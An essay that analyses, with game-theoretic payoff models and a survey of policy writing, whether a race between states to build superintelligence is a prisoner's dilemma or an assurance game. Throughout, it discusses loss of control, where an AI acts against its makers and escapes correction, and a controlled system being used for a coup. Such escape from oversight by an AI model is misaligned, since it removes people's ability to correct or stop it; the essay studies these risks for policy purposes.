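# Is preventing uncontrollable superintelligence a common-aversion problem or a prisoner's dilemma?

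## The games and the terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and they can no longer stop or correct it. Suppose two rival states could each build a superintelligence. Each wants to have one first, because a system that obeyed its makers might bring a large military and economic lead. Neither wants a superintelligence to escape control, whoever built it, because the escape could ruin both states. Each state can build or refrain, and its outcome depends on both choices.

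Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, offers several models of the situation. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by building superintelligence whether or not the other does, although both would be better off if neither built it than if both did. On a rival view, the two states face a common-aversion problem, in which both want to avoid the same catastrophe and need only coordinate to do so.

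The label matters because it determines what kind of agreement could work. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would gain by signing a ban and then secretly breaking it, so the ban needs inspectors who can detect cheating and penalties that outweigh the gain from it. In a coordination problem, the parties have to agree on one arrangement, but anyone who then departs from it is immediately worse off. For example, drivers need little policing to keep to the side of the road that everyone else uses.

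### Four outcomes, five games

Two choices on each side make four possible outcomes. Game theorists give a letter to the value, or payoff, that a state puts on each:

- T, for temptation: it builds and the other restrains.
- R, for reward: both restrain.
- P, for punishment: both build.
- S, for sucker's payoff: it restrains and the other builds.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used games of this kind to ask when states that want only safety end up arming against each other. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, described a wider range of these games, classified by how a state ranks the four outcomes. Both write C for cooperate and D for defect, so their DC, CC, DD and CD correspond to T, R, P and S.

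A state's best reply is the choice that serves it best given what the other state does. To find it, the state compares T with R if it expects the other to restrain, and P with S if it expects the other to build. A choice that is better in both cases is dominant. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither state gains by changing its choice alone.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player ranks the payoffs T, R, P, S from best to worst. In Oye's version of the story behind the name, the authorities hold two suspects and can convict them only of a minor crime unless one informs on the other. A suspect who informs on a silent partner goes free, while the partner gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get a moderate one. Each suspect does better by informing, whatever the partner does, so both inform and serve longer than if they had kept quiet.

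In the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt or trust dilemma, players rank the outcomes R, T, P, S from best to worst. In the Rousseau parable that gives the stag hunt its name, hunters who all stay at their posts catch the stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, he eats a little and the rest get nothing. In Jervis's international version, every state's first choice is general disarmament, followed by being armed while others are not, then an arms competition with a high risk of war, and last being disarmed while others are armed.

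Aggarwal and Dupont, in *Collaboration and coordination in the global political economy*, a textbook chapter, rank the outcomes of both games from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Here are their numbers for two states, A and B, with A's rank first:

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A builds, B restrains | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| A restrains, B builds | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
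| Both build | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The two columns differ only in that the 3 and the 4 are swapped. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state would rather have superintelligence alone than have neither side get it, while in an assurance game it prefers the reverse. In both games, a state that expects its rival to build will build too. The assurance game therefore has two equilibria, and both states can end up building even though each would gladly have held back if the other had.

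Scholars disagree about how likely that is. Aggarwal and Dupont think it rather unlikely, because the good outcome attracts both players so strongly. Jervis is more pessimistic, because a hunter may doubt that the others understand the situation, can resist chasing a rabbit, or trust one another, and voicing the doubt gives them a reason to leave first. Unlike the hunters, states must also worry that a government that sincerely wants restraint today cannot bind its successors. The further S lies below P, the more confidence a state needs before it will take the risk.

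Chicken has the order T, R, S, P. Two drivers race towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve, but the worst result for both is that neither does. Neither choice is dominant, because a driver does best to swerve if the other goes straight and to go straight if the other swerves. Jervis points out that a prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken when mutual defection is so bad that both sides rank it last. For the two states, that would mean that building side by side is so dangerous that each would rather let its rival build alone. But each would also have a reason to persuade the other that it will never back down, and Jervis lists the familiar tactics of making binding commitments, appearing irrational and pretending not to understand the situation.

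In deadlock the order is T, P, R, S. Building is dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but both states also prefer mutual building to mutual restraint, so no ban could leave both better off. Oye gives the example of a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer an arms race to arms control. He also cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice that an observer who sees conflict should consider deadlock before wondering why the parties failed to act on a shared interest.

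Finally, restraint itself may be dominant, when R beats T and S beats P. Each state then holds back whatever it expects the other to do, and there is no dilemma for a treaty to solve. Oye uses a different test for what game theorists call harmony, which is whether a state prefers restraining alone to building alone (S above T). A state with the order R, T, S, P fails Oye's test, even though restraint is its best reply to anything the rival does. Dominance seems the better test for superintelligence, because a government might well prefer its own system to a rival's if one must exist, yet see nothing to gain from building a second alongside a rival's.

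### Common interests and common aversions

The phrase "common aversion" comes from the political scientist Arthur Stein. In *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), reprinted with slight changes in his book *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990), Stein asked why self-interested states ever bind themselves to joint rules instead of deciding alone. He found two kinds of situation in which they have reason to do so.

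A dilemma of common interests arises when states that choose separately reach an equilibrium, though all of them prefer some other outcome. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case. The remedy, which Stein calls collaboration, requires the parties to define cheating, be able to observe it, and guard against it for as long as the agreement lasts. Examples include the American-Soviet agreements on strategic arms and the International Coffee Agreement, which had elaborate machinery for checking compliance.

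A dilemma of common aversions arises when each side's best choice depends on the other's, no single outcome is everybody's favourite, and there is at least one outcome that all want to avoid. The parties can avoid that outcome by coordinating. For example, pilots and air traffic controllers who share no other language avoid disasters by speaking English, as an international convention requires. Such a convention is self-enforcing because breaking it immediately harms whoever does so, even if nobody retaliates. Parties sometimes threaten to leave, but they do so openly, to force a switch to an arrangement they prefer.

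The names "common interests" and "common aversions" are easy to misread. "Common interests" sounds friendlier, but it covers the case in which each side is tempted to cheat. And a shared fear is not enough to make a case one of common aversions. Stein's example is the tragedy of the commons, in which herders with open access to a pasture graze it bare. No herder wants the pasture ruined, but each would rather help overgraze it than hold back while others graze, so the order is T, R, P, S and this is a prisoner's dilemma. Likewise, two states that both fear losing control of superintelligence are in a prisoner's dilemma if each would rather join a dangerous race than stand by while its rival takes a risk that endangers both, and would also rather win alone than see both restrain themselves.

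Both sides in an assurance game have the same favourite outcome, so it is not a dilemma of common aversions, and that outcome is an equilibrium, so it is not a dilemma of common interests either. Stein discusses the game before either dilemma, among the situations that need no joint rules, because both sides will choose the outcome they like best if each knows what the other wants. At most, they may need reassurance. His example is extradition, where some states accept informal reciprocity and others insist on a treaty. An assurance agreement passes the strict test of self-enforcement, because a state that breaks it drops at once from its best outcome to its second best.

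Jervis argues that inspection still helps where each side will cooperate if it expects the other to, because it relieves immediate worries and gives warning of trouble. In this kind of game, an assurance game, inspectors mostly have to show honest parties that the others are honest. That may be easier than catching parties that want to cheat, which inspectors have to do in a prisoner's dilemma, but it could require much the same access to the same buildings.

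Chicken is a dilemma of common aversions, but Stein sets it apart in a footnote because either coordination or collaboration can solve it. The drivers can coordinate on which of them swerves, or collaborate by both swerving and accepting their second-best outcome. Collaboration needs enforcement because each driver still gains by going straight when the other swerves. Applied to superintelligence, this means that an agreement for one state to build and the other to hold back would enforce itself, while mutual restraint would still need policing. Stein notes that preemption can also settle a common aversion, since one side moves first and the other has to defer. If both sides try it, they bring about the outcome they wanted to avoid.

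The labels "prisoner's dilemma" and "common aversion" don't quite correspond to a hard problem and an easy one, and they leave out the assurance game. Someone who argues that two rivals would both hold back if each could count on the other is describing an assurance game, even if they call it something else.

Later scholars took up the broad contrast. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, argued that the field had mistaken the prisoner's dilemma for the whole problem of cooperation, and that the two games lead to institutions that differ in how formal, stable and adaptable they are. Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, argued that multilateral arrangements can be workable and efficient for coordination problems but not for collaboration problems. If that is right, a state that misjudges the game may also build the wrong kind of institution.

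### Finding out which game it is

Listing these orderings is much easier than learning which one a government has. Haggard and Simmons (1987) wrote in *Theories of international regimes*, "Deciding what the game is may be as difficult as solving it," and warned against the temptation to infer the payoffs from the outcome. That warning applies here because mutual building is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock and in the assurance game, so an observer cannot tell which of the three games two states are in just by seeing them race.

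Governments may not have ranked all four outcomes themselves. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. The memorandum compares a British line alone, a Russian line alone, and both, and recommends building. It never mentions the outcome in which neither builds. Without a value for R, the payoff from that outcome, nobody can say whether Britain was in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

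The payoffs can also change. Oye notes that a change in the value of one outcome can turn one game into another, and Stein gives a case in which science caused the change. In the middle of the nineteenth century, states still used quarantine rules as weapons of international rivalry because there was no agreed knowledge of how diseases spread. Later discoveries about microbes, mosquitoes and rat fleas gave them a basis for agreement. The probability a government assigns to losing control of a superintelligence once one exists (p) could affect its payoffs in a similar way.

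The two states may also have different preferences. Aggarwal and Dupont describe a game they call "called bluff", in which one player has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma and the other has those of chicken. The prisoner's dilemma player builds whatever the other does. The chicken player fears joint building most, so it holds back and gets its second-worst outcome. The state that is more afraid of a race would thus be the only one to hold back.

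Stein raises a more radical possibility, that states care only about the gap between their own gains and their rival's. Such states have no common interests. The gap is zero whether both restrain themselves or both build, so they would consider even a disaster that ruined both equally no worse than safety. Few governments can think this way about their own destruction, but a milder concern with relative position raises T and lowers S, and both changes favour building.

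When the same players repeat a prisoner's dilemma without a known end, each can retaliate if the other cheats, and the fear of losing future cooperation may deter both from cheating. Oye adds that one round must not alter the payoffs of the next. A surprise attack does alter them, so states that contemplate one are close to playing a single round. Building a superintelligence would probably alter them too, since the winner might be beyond retaliation and a loss of control might leave nobody to retaliate. Retaliation could still protect an agreement if it came earlier, in response to visible steps towards building a superintelligence.

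Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects to picking one game. There are nearly always many ways to write a treaty, and the parties rank them differently. They must therefore first bargain over terms, which resembles coordination with conflicting interests, and then enforce the result, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma. The longer the parties expect an agreement to last, the easier it is to enforce by threats of future retaliation, but the more reason each has to hold out for better terms. Two states could agree that restraint is better than a race and still spend years arguing over what counts as building superintelligence.

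## How the estimated chance of losing control decides the game

A state that stays out of a race to superintelligence may lose to its rival, while a state that joins may win and then lose control of its own system. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes being overtaken as a familiar danger from past arms races, and losing control to far more intelligent agents as a new one that could endanger human survival. Which game two states are in depends on how they weigh these two dangers, and a small model makes the dependence exact.

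### The model

The model is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of anything. Each state compares every outcome with the status quo, in which nobody has superintelligence and which counts as 0. The other quantities are:

- V: what a state gains if it alone controls a superintelligence.
- D: what it loses if its rival alone controls one.
- L: what it loses if any superintelligence escapes control, whoever built it.
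- p: the chance that a project ends in loss of control. Both states share one estimate of p, although real governments may disagree about it or trust their own engineers more than their rival's.

The sum V + D is the first-mover advantage, the gap between having a controlled superintelligence first and watching the rival have it.

Both states choose once, at the same time. If both build, each project may escape control independently of the other. The chance that neither escapes is (1 − p)², and the chance that at least one does is 2p − p², or 36% if each project has a 20% risk. If neither escapes, each state is equally likely to come out ahead, so on average it gets (V − D)/2.

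Weighting each result by its probability gives the four payoffs:

- T (build alone) = (1 − p)V − pL
- R (both restrain) = 0
- P (both build) = (1 − p)²(V − D)/2 − (2p − p²)L
- S (restrain alone) = −(1 − p)D − pL

The term −pL appears in S as well as T, because a state that doesn't build still suffers if its rival loses control.

### Two thresholds

Suppose that the rival restrains. A state then compares T with R, and building pays as long as (1 − p)V is greater than pL. It stops paying at

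p = V/(V + L).

We call this the solo threshold. It does not depend on D, so fear of a rival's superintelligence, however strong, gives a government no reason to build if it is sure that the rival will not.

Now suppose that the rival builds. The state compares P with S, and the difference between them is

P − S = (1 − p) × [(1 − p)(V − D)/2 + D − pL].

By joining the race, the state swaps a certain defeat for an even chance of victory, but it also creates another system that might escape. The two effects balance when the square bracket equals zero, which happens at

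p = (V + D)/(2L + V − D).

This is the joining threshold. It rises with D, so the more a government fears its rival winning, the more risk it will accept to join the race. If D is as large as L, the threshold reaches 100%: a government that thinks life under its rival's superintelligence would be as bad as the catastrophe will join a race at any risk short of certainty.

When p is below both thresholds, building is the dominant strategy, and when p is above both, restraint is. When p is between them, the game depends on which threshold is lower. If the solo threshold is lower, each state does what it expects the other to do, which is the assurance game. If the joining threshold is lower, each does the opposite of what it expects the other to do, which is chicken.

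### Fearful states

Take two states that fear defeat more than they desire victory, with V = 1, D = 4 and L = 10. The solo threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%, and the joining threshold is 5/17, or 29.4%. Here are the payoffs at three values of p:

| Outcome | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build alone (T) | 0.45 | −1.20 | −4.50 |
| Both restrain (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both build (P) | −2.33 | −4.56 | −7.88 |
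| Restrain alone (S) | −4.30 | −5.20 | −7.00 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Restraint dominant |

At a 5% chance of losing control, each state wants to be the only builder and fears being the only one that holds back. Both therefore build and end up at −2.33, although they could have had 0. Manheim (2026) describes this end of the range in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*. Manheim argues that if a superintelligence would be at least broadly aligned with human values, breaking an agreement brings a tremendous advantage, and any treaty looks unstable.

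When the estimated chance of losing control is 20%, building alone is worse than the status quo, so neither state wants to build unless the other does. If one does build, the other would rather join the race, for a payoff of −4.56, than stay out, for −5.20. At 50%, a state does better by staying out even if it expects its rival to build, because the extra risk from its own project outweighs the value of a chance at victory.

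When p is between 9.1% and 29.4%, the game is an assurance game, but the confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint varies widely across that range. In the model, if p is 10%, a state gains only 0.1 by holding back when its rival does too and loses about 1.5 when its rival builds, so it needs to be 94% sure of the rival's restraint before holding back is the better bet. If p is 20%, it needs to be 35% sure, and if p is 25%, only 14%. Jervis's doubts about whether the hunters in a stag hunt will stay at their posts fit the low end of the range, while Aggarwal and Dupont's expectation that they usually will fits the high end. Just above the solo threshold, a treaty would need nearly as much inspection as in a prisoner's dilemma, even though neither side wants to cheat.

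### Ambitious states

The game need not become an assurance game as the estimate of p rises. If two states want victory badly and could live with defeat, with V = 5, D = 1 and L = 10, the solo threshold is now 33.3% and the joining threshold is 25%, so the order has reversed.

| Range of p | Game | Example | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Deadlock | 5% | 4.25 | 0 | 0.83 | −1.45 |
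| 8.7% to 25% | Prisoner's dilemma | 20% | 2.00 | 0 | −2.32 | −2.80 |
| 25% to 33.3% | Chicken | 30% | 0.50 | 0 | −4.12 | −3.70 |
| Above 33.3% | Restraint dominant | 50% | −2.50 | 0 | −7.00 | −5.50 |

When the estimated chance of losing control, p, is below 8.7%, the states prefer a race to the status quo, because an even chance of winning 5 or losing 1 outweighs the small risk of catastrophe. Once p rises past 8.7%, the payoff from a race, P, falls below 0 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

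When the estimated chance of losing control is between 25% and 33.3%, each state still wants to be the only builder, but neither wants to build if the other does. Defeat lowers a state's payoff by only 1, which is too little to justify the added danger of a second project. Greater alarm about losing control has therefore changed the game, but mutual restraint still needs policing, and both states now have a reason to bluff.

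Comparing the two formulas shows that the states pass through an assurance game if L(V − D) is less than 2VD, and through chicken if it is greater. Whenever D is at least as large as V, the left side is zero or negative, so two states that fear defeat at least as much as they want victory always take the assurance path. With V = 5 and L = 10, states take the chicken path if D is below 2.5 and the assurance path if it is above. A race as commonly pictured, in which each side is driven mainly by fear of the other's winning, therefore follows the assurance path. Chicken fits governments that are driven by the wish to win and expect a rival's victory to be tolerable.

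### Whether a second builder adds risk

So far, every extra project has been another chance for something to escape. Change that one assumption, so that two projects together carry the same risk p as one. The payoff from mutual building becomes

P = (1 − p)(V − D)/2 − pL.

Both P and S now contain the same −pL, and it cancels when the state compares them:

P − S = (1 − p)(V + D)/2.

This is positive at every p below 100%. Once the rival is building, a state that joins gets half of the first-mover advantage at no extra risk, so building is always its best reply. L drops out of the comparison, so a worse catastrophe would not deter a state from joining a race that has already begun.

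The solo threshold does not change, because it concerns a single project. The fearful states are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma below 9.1% and in an assurance game at any higher chance, so restraint never becomes dominant. The ambitious states are in deadlock below 16.7%, in a prisoner's dilemma from there to 33.3%, and in an assurance game above that. Chicken no longer occurs, because it requires a state that would back out of a race.

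Several published models make some form of this assumption. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, supposes that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent it from arising. If the first escapes, nobody can build a defence in time, and if it is under control, its owner can keep later ones safe. Only the winner's system matters, so a second competitor affects who wins but not the danger.

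Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach the same conclusion with a different argument in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They assume that exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. They also assume that both countries suffer a fixed loss if either speeds up by neglecting safety, and that the loss is no larger if both do. In all the games they analyse, a country wants to speed up if it believes its rival will. But they list the fixed loss among the model's limitations and say that the game would change if it were more dangerous for both countries to speed up than for one.

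Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws the most pessimistic conclusion, that even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe will not deter anyone from deploying AGI. The model compares the payoff of the state that deploys first with that of the state that follows. Both suffer the same ruin if the system is misaligned, so the ruin term cancels, by the same algebra as in P − S above. But it cancels only if the rival is going to deploy anyway. When the rival holds back, the alternative to building is the status quo, which carries no ruin, so a larger L does deter. Tan acknowledges this difference, distinguishing a race already under way from the earlier decision about whether to start one.

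In Tan's model, more time for safety research makes the system safer, but Tan compares the leader and the follower at the same deployment date, so a state gains no safety by stepping back. In practice, its rival might feel less hurried and take longer, which would make the risk lower than if both had raced.

The two versions of the small model are really the ends of one scale. Imagine all the cases in which the rival's project, on its own, would have stayed under control. In some fraction of them, call it a, the state causes a catastrophe by joining the race. Putting a into the formulas gives a simple result: joining stops paying when

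a = (V + D)/(2L + V − D).

The right-hand side is the old joining threshold, but p no longer appears. Whether to build depends on how dangerous one project is if the rival holds back, but only on the danger a second project adds, a, if the rival is building. The value of a is p if the two projects fail independently and 0 if they share a single risk. For the fearful states, restraint is the best reply to a rival that builds once a exceeds 29.4%.

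This means a government could be extremely worried about superintelligence and still have reason to join a race. Suppose it puts p at 40%. If it means that each project has an independent 40% chance of failing, then a is also 40%, and the fearful states both stay out. But it might mean there is a 40% chance that nobody knows how to control such a system, in which case every project fails, and a 60% chance that the known methods work for everyone. Then a is 0, because a second project fails only if the first has already caused a catastrophe, and the states are in an assurance game even though p is still 40%. Rival laboratories that train similar systems by similar methods probably share many of their flaws, which makes a lower than p.

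Other considerations push it up, including the possibility that the loser of a race doesn't stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) ends its model when one state develops superintelligence, but notes that the loser might still build its own and so change the chance of a loss of control. How much this matters depends on whether the first superintelligence could contain a second one that escaped. If containment works half the time, the fearful states' joining threshold for p doubles, from 29.4% to 59%. If it works more than about seven times in ten, restraint never becomes dominant. A reply under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues more generally that if a loser's misaligned system could still cause doom, restraint would be the only equilibrium across the upper part of the range.

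A rival can also make the leading project more dangerous. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that racing for capabilities conflicts with the careful work that control requires, so developers on both sides find their systems increasingly hard to control. This danger counts towards a in the model, even if the second project never produces a superintelligence, because its existence makes the first team cut corners. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Root models the race with cumulative risks, including proliferation, and finds that such risks could create conditions for cooperation.

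The remaining danger that Rendall and colleagues describe, that a race could trigger a war, has a similar effect. They suggest that states might hand more nuclear decisions to machines and misjudge a shifting balance of power. In the fearful states' prisoner's dilemma at p = 5%, joining a race is better than staying out by 1.97. If the danger of war arises only when both sides build, an expected loss of 2 from war would outweigh that advantage and turn the game into chicken, even if the estimated chance of losing control stayed the same.

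The evidence does not settle how large a is. Haste seems the strongest reason to think a is well above 0, because haste can add risk even if two superintelligences never exist at once. But a value above 29.4% is a demanding condition, since the second competitor would have to make unsafe nearly a third of the futures that would otherwise have been safe. A government that thinks its rival is already racing recklessly may doubt that its own entry would make that much difference.

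Even with a at 0, however, mutual restraint becomes easier to achieve in the assurance game as p rises. At p = 20%, a fearful state must be 63% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. At 50% it needs to be only 22% sure, and at 90% only 3%. Mutual building is still an equilibrium at that point, but the states would reach it only if they distrusted each other almost completely.

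### When catastrophe is certain

If p is 100%, T, P and S all equal −L, while R is still 0. A state that builds alone destroys itself along with its rival, so it gives up no advantage by not building, and the dilemma disappears. A treaty is useful when a state would otherwise do something that it wants its rival not to do. Here neither state needs one, because neither has a reason to build.

When p is 100%, restraint is only weakly dominant. It is better than building if the rival restrains and no worse if the rival builds, because everyone is then ruined either way. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* treats this as irrelevant in practice because p is not 100%. That conclusion follows from its assumption that only the winner's system matters. If a second project adds risk, restraint becomes dominant well below 100%. For the fearful states, the threshold is 29.4% if failures are independent.

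Some people think losing control is almost certain. According to *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the institute's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. If two governments both held this view, and each knew the other did, they would have little to negotiate. If only one held it, that government would refuse to build such AI but would still have strong reason to try to stop the other from building it.

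Expecting doom can also make people less cooperative. Levinson (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence, Certainty of Doom, and the Logic of Selfishness*, starts from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the hope of future cooperation can deter cheating. If the players know which round is last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the present. Levinson argues that people who think superintelligence is likely enough to wipe out humanity may therefore find it rational to behave selfishly now.

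Levinson's example gives each player 3 if both stay quiet, 1 if both inform, and 5 to a lone informant, whose partner gets 0. Suppose each player stays quiet until the other informs, then informs in every later round. Staying quiet is then worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance of another round. A player who thinks the world will probably end before the next round would inform at once.

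Levinson's players cannot prevent the catastrophe, which comes from outside and ends the game early. In the small model, catastrophe happens only if one of the two players builds, so restraint keeps the game going and becomes more valuable as p rises. Both arguments are sound on their own assumptions, and which one fits depends on who is deciding. Two governments that control the only serious projects can prevent the catastrophe by holding back. A government that expects a third country or a private company to build anyway is closer to Levinson's position. It may see no reason to forgo what it can gain from advanced AI in the meantime, and by pursuing those gains it could help cause the catastrophe it expects.

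### How likely and how bad

"The risk from superintelligence" can mean the probability of catastrophe or its severity, p or L, and the two do different work. Keep the fearful states' V = 1 and D = 4, let failures be independent again, and vary L:

| L | Solo threshold | Joining threshold | Game at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 71.4% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 | 9.1% | 29.4% | Assurance game |
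| 50 | 2.0% | 5.2% | Restraint dominant |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | Restraint dominant |

A government that puts p, the chance of losing control, at 10% could be in any of three games, depending on how bad it thinks the catastrophe would be. Asking it only about probability would not reveal which. Roussel and colleagues hold p at 15% in their model and work out how bad the catastrophe, L, must be to change what the fearful states do. Those states lose the temptation to build alone once L passes 5.7, and they stay out of a race altogether once it passes 18.2.

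The expected loss, pL, is not enough to measure the risk, because a higher p also makes a state less likely to enjoy the prize, while a higher L leaves the odds of winning unchanged. For the ambitious states, with V = 5 and D = 1, a 40% chance of losing 10 and a 4% chance of losing 100 both give an expected loss of 4 from one project. In the first case restraint is dominant. In the second the states are playing chicken, because a lone builder's 96% chance of winning 5 is worth 4.8, which is more than the expected loss. A small chance of a large disaster therefore deters a lone builder less than a large chance of a smaller disaster with the same expected loss.

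A common argument against any pause depends on how L compares with V. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes the writer Hunter Ash as saying that deterrence cannot work unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. The solo threshold is 50% only if L equals V, meaning doom is exactly as bad as victory is good. The post argues that doom is probably at least nine times as bad, which would put the threshold at 10% or lower, and could plausibly be 99 times as bad, which would put it at 1%.

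For a government whose first concern is its own survival, ratios like these are easier to believe than Ash's. But they depend on what a government values, which no experiment on an AI system could establish. A commenter under the post objects that victory might bring control over the resources of the whole reachable universe, which could make V larger than L. The commenter doubts that real leaders calculate this way, but suggests that someone who expects to die of old age might have a more personal motive, the hope that superintelligence would arrive in time to prevent it. The post's author replies that most officials do not consider life extension, though the heads of AI laboratories might. If so, a laboratory and the government that oversees it could be playing different games even if they agree on p.

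## The argument that fear for survival makes it an assurance game

Advocates of racing to superintelligence seldom write out payoffs, but most of them describe something like an ordinary arms race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives a simple version. Nuclear weapons cost 1 to build, and a state that gets them first can take 2 from its rival. If only one state builds them, it gains 1 and its rival loses 2, but if both do, each loses 1. Each state is better off building whatever the other does, so both build. Opponents of the race reply that a superintelligence also endangers the state that makes it, so states that care most about their own survival would hold back if they could trust each other to do the same.

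### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*. He claims that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, because billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He argues that nuclear weapons would not protect the loser, since better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable its missiles.

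Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty fanciful, because governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind might mean falling behind for good. The arms agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. An agreement not to build superintelligence would be far less stable, because the first state to break it could dominate the rest. He therefore wants the democracies to get about two years ahead and spend part of that lead on safety. Once America was clearly going to win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting rules on safety and proliferation.

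James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in October 2025 that a moratorium would slow innovation, strengthen bureaucrats and "hand an enormous advantage to China". *The Selfish Moratorium*, a reply from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, quotes the line. Pethokoukis has also asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled the first powerful language model in 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind. A 2026 issue of his newsletter, *FP! Week In Review #41*, dismissed a plan for the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040 as absurd. ITIF, another Washington think tank, argues in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) that calls for a ban rest on speculation and that nations that restrict inquiry fall behind.

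These arguments combine two motives. Aschenbrenner describes an incentive to race ahead and the fear that others will act on it. The incentive means that a state would build even if its rival held back (T above R), while the fear means only that it would build if its rival did (P above S). A prisoner's dilemma requires both motives, and states that have only the fear are in an assurance game.

### The Manhattan Trap

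Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states have only the fear. The title refers to proposals for an American crash programme like the one that produced the atomic bomb. For the sake of argument, they accept the advocates' premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Political scientists call this view of states defensive realism. They then argue that the same premises make a race extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

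The first is war. An advantage is decisive only if it defeats nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would see an unfinished superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centres and chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. The builder would be safe from attack if its rival did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the builder would have nobody to race. Secrecy would also protect it, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. Or the rival might choose not to attack because it expected to win, which implies a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

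The second danger is loss of control. A system that could overwhelm every army could also overwhelm its makers. A decisive lead also probably requires capabilities to rise very fast, since otherwise rivals could catch up or intervene. That speed would make the system harder to control, because methods that worked on one system might fail on a far more capable successor, with little time to devise new ones.

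Finally, whoever controlled the system would have a decisive advantage at home. A company, a project leader or a part of the security services could use it to stage a coup, and the haste and secrecy of a race would make political oversight harder. America might therefore lose its liberal democracy in a race meant to protect it from China.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that, given these dangers, each state would prefer that neither build a superintelligence and would build one only if it expected the other to. They call this assurance game a trust dilemma.

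The argument from war seems the best of the three, because it could deter even a state that wants to win. In the small model, the fearful states (V = 1, D = 4, L = 10) were in a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of losing control was 5%, but building alone was worth only 0.45. An expected loss of 0.5 from a rival's attack would remove that temptation. Aschenbrenner himself expects states to have tremendous incentives to strike first. But a state that holds back for this reason is responding to its rival's threat of punishment, which is how states enforce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

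Hendrycks and colleagues propose "mutually assured AI malfunction", under which states would sabotage, hack or, as a last resort, bomb any project that came close to superintelligence. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that this deterrence might buy time but would probably be temporary, since better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge data centres. If projects also become hard to hack, states will be able to stop them only with missiles, and one state might fire on a mistaken suspicion. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

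Katzke and Futerman conclude that the chance of losing control is high, though they decline to estimate it. Their argument only gives reason to think that the chance is higher if the advantage is decisive than if it is not. If a decisive advantage raised the chance from 1% to 5%, states that fear for their survival would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

Whether the danger to democracy is a deterrent depends on who is deciding. A legislature has good reason to fear it, but a ruler who expects to control the system might see concentrated power as a benefit.

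### If survival is all that counts

Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends heavily on what they assume states want. They treat human extinction and falling under a rival's power as equally bad, and they count no gain from winning. In the small model, this means V = 0 and D = L. The solo threshold, V/(V + L), is then 0, and the joining threshold is 100%. The states are in an assurance game at every value of p between these thresholds, so Katzke and Futerman don't need to estimate p. But their assumptions also remove the temptation to build alone before any of the three dangers has an effect.

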